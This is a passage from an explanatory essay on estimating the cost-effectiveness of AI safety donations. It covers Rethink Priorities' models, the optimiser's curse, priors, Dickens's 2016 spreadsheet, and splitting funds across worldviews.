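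Discounting only the best outcomes can also turn a positive result negative. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, which explains the 2026 successor to the cross-cause model, describes an "upside-skeptical" setting that discounts the best 2.5 percent of simulated results and leaves the rest unchanged. Under expected value, the model's AI safety fund scores about 10³⁰ because it might save a vast number of future people. Under the upside-skeptical setting, it scores about −3 × 10³¹, while the score of GiveWell's fund falls by 1 percent.

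A project's expected value can turn negative when the calculation ignores the best outcomes but still counts the harmful ones, so a negative value does not show that AI safety work is harmful. Suppose a project has a 2 percent chance of doing 100 units of good, a 1 percent chance of doing 50 units of harm and otherwise no effect. Its expected value is 1.5. Ignoring the best 2 percent of outcomes leaves only the harm and lowers the value to −0.5. A donor who distrusts extreme results in both directions would have to discount the harm too.

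*Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of the 2023 research, found that research too inconclusive to show that existential risk should no longer be the top priority.

### Picking the highest estimate

Errors also affect which organisation a donor picks. Suppose 20 organisations all do 1 unit of good per dollar, and a modeller's estimate for each is typically off by a factor of three in either direction. The highest of the 20 estimates will usually be about 7. If the typical error is a factor of ten, the highest estimate will usually be about 67. A donor who picks the organisation with the highest estimate is mostly picking the one whose estimate has the largest error in its favour. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

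Choosing the organisation with the highest estimate favours those that people know least about. If 20 organisations are equally good, but estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.5 for the ten that are well studied and by a factor of ten for the ten that are speculative, the highest estimate will belong to a speculative one about 99 times in 100.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors should correct for this by combining each estimate with their prior expectation, as in the earlier example of two charities estimated at 100 and 5 units of good per pound. Estimates in this field tend to be wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed amount, so it makes sense to average the estimate and the prior on a logarithmic scale.

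Suppose a donor's prior is that the median organisation does 1 unit of good per dollar and that organisations typically differ from it by a factor of three. A model estimates that organisation A does 30 units per dollar, with a typical error factor of ten, and that organisation B does 4, with a typical error factor of 1.5. Combining each estimate with the prior gives an expected value of 3.1 for A and 3.6 for B, so the donor should choose B, even though A's original estimate was more than seven times as high.

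But if the donor believes that organisations typically differ by a factor of ten, the results are 21 for A and 4.2 for B. The estimates and their errors are the same in both cases, so the results change only because the donor's belief does. AI safety has no collection of measured impacts that would show how much organisations differ.

### Dickens's 2016 model

In *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*, Dickens (2016) built this correction into a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet measured value relative to the direct benefit of giving cash to poor households, and the prior's typical spread was about a factor of three. The correction lowered the estimated value of AI safety research from around 100 times that of animal advocacy to half that of animal advocacy, because the AI safety estimate was much more uncertain.

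An earlier version of the model favoured AI safety, but it couldn't combine good and bad effects and left out some benefits of persuading people to care about animals. Dickens was surprised by the new result but thought it would be silly to build a model and then ignore it.

The model's original priors were higher for animal advocacy and AI safety research than for cash transfers, and gave the two causes values of 20,000 and 10,000. When every prior had a median of 1, these values fell by a factor of more than 80, to 240 and 119, but their order stayed the same. Widening the prior's typical spread from a factor of three to about six made effects on the far future look about 100 times as important. With a factor of 1,000, AI safety overtook animal advocacy. Dickens considered a prior that wide implausible, but a Pareto distribution, the next most plausible shape for the prior, also makes promising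 but weakly supported projects look much better.

Carl Shulman objected in the comments that the model applied the prior inconsistently, discounting some kinds of evidence and not others. Shulman also found contradictory inputs. For example, the model gave a mind designed for maximum happiness, running on as much energy as a human brain, only 25,000 times the value of one insect. By Shulman's count, a human brain has about a million times as many nerve cells as a typical insect's, so these inputs made the designed mind much less efficient than insects at producing happiness. Dickens agreed with most of the criticisms and promised to change the spreadsheet.

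A prior can't correct for every mistake in an estimate. At first, teaching AI researchers to care about animals looked about ten times as good as anything else in the model. Dickens then found an arithmetic error that had inflated the original estimate by several orders of magnitude. After the correction, this work looked slightly worse than AI safety research. The prior had reduced the estimate only as far as the estimate's stated uncertainty required, and that uncertainty did not include the chance of a spreadsheet error.

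Karnofsky later described the problem on the GiveWell blog by contrasting two ways of thinking. Sequence thinking follows one chain of assumptions to its conclusion, as these models do, so a single extreme number can determine the result. Cluster thinking uses several separate arguments and limits the influence of each. Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for choosing what to do, though he finds sequence thinking better for generating ideas and making assumptions visible.

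### Whether to build the models at all

The main arguments against such models appear in the replies to Trazzi's 2025 question about an AI safety equivalent of GiveWell. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy after working at GiveWell, wrote that AI changes too quickly for estimates to stay useful. A line of research can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and an organisation that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. By contrast, GiveWell can rely on studies that take many years to complete. Zabel also thought few small and medium-sized donors would act on the estimates.

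Neel Nanda thought a single set of figures for everyone was bound to fail because people disagree about fundamental questions. Two donors may differ over whether alignment is solvable, whether governments will act and how soon AI will arrive. Averaging their answers may produce a set of assumptions that neither donor believes.

Dickens thought people should build more of these models, while accepting that a modeller would have to invent some of the inputs, that readers would dispute them and that different inputs would change the results radically. Dickens had recently modelled AnimalHarmBench, a test of how AI models treat animal welfare, and linked to the model in the discussion. About two hours later, somebody who knew the project's costs replied that the true cost was about a tenth of the model's estimate. Nobody could have corrected the estimate so precisely if Dickens had only written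 that the test seemed expensive for what it achieved.

Abramovitch and Austin's ranking of video channels had a similar effect, because donors could see from the creators' objections which disagreements better data would settle. A donor who doesn't accept every weight in the ranking can still use it to ask the most expensive channel to justify its spending.

Defenders of explicit models also point out that a donor who refuses to build one still has to compare organisations. In its May 2026 announcement of a fund based on its model, Rethink Priorities argued that there is little reason to think the models in people's heads do any better. A commenter replied that the explicit model also depends on perhaps hundreds of subjective choices, and worried that too many of the people making them had a background in animal welfare. The organisation's head, Marcus Davis, disputed this description of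 the team and asked for examples of biased inputs. Readers can check the published inputs, but they will find it harder to notice a consideration the whole team overlooked.

Zabel's point about speed applies most strongly to a detailed model that takes a year to build. A rough model that takes a day can be useful even if it is out of date within six months, as long as the donor acts only on large differences.

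### Separate estimates for each worldview

Nanda suggested estimating what an extra million dollars would do under each of several worldviews. A worldview here is a consistent set of answers to the questions that divide people. Suppose one worldview holds that researchers can solve alignment in time, and the other that only strict laws can prevent a catastrophe. These invented figures give the microdooms averted per $1 million:

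| Organisation | If research can succeed | If only laws can help |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | 4 | −2 |
| Policy campaign | −2 | 4 |
| Independent testing group | 2 | 2 |

In the first worldview the campaign does harm by provoking a backlash against all safety work, and in the second the research group does harm by speeding up AI. The table separates disagreements about the world from disagreements about the organisations, so two people with different worldviews can both accept it. They can also both reject a fourth organisation that does worse than the testing group in both columns.

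The donor still has to use the table to decide how to divide the money. One method is to give each worldview a share in proportion to its probability. If the two are equally likely, half the money goes to the research group and half to the campaign. This averts 1 microdoom per $1 million whichever worldview is right, whereas giving everything to the testing group averts 2. Averaging each organisation's results across the two worldviews leads the donor to the testing group, which scores 2 while the others score 1.

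Averaging scores across worldviews works badly when one worldview produces much larger scores than the others. In an example from Rethink Priorities, a donor gives 80 percent weight to a view that is sceptical of extreme benefits and 20 percent to one that accepts them and counts distant future generations. If the donor splits $10 million by these weights and gives each share to the fund that scores best under that view, GiveWell's fund gets $8 million and a biosecurity fund gets $2 million. If the donor averages the scores instead, biosecurity gets all $10 million, because scores under the second view are around 10³¹, while the top score under the first is about 20,000. This problem is smaller within AI safety if results under every worldview are measured in microdooms.

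Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes six ways of combining worldviews, including a form of bargaining between them. The organisation is unsure which is best, so it gives each method a weight and averages the six allocations. The result still depends on the probabilities of the worldviews, the weights of the methods and choices such as where to start discounting extreme results. It also depends on how the model divides the total extinction risk between AI, biological and nuclear dangers. A small change in that division can move a large part of the budget.

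A small donor has less reason than a large fund to divide a gift between worldviews, because other donors' money is already divided between them. If returns are logarithmic and neither worldview's work does harm, a donor with $100,000 who finds two worldviews equally plausible can give everything to the one with less funding.
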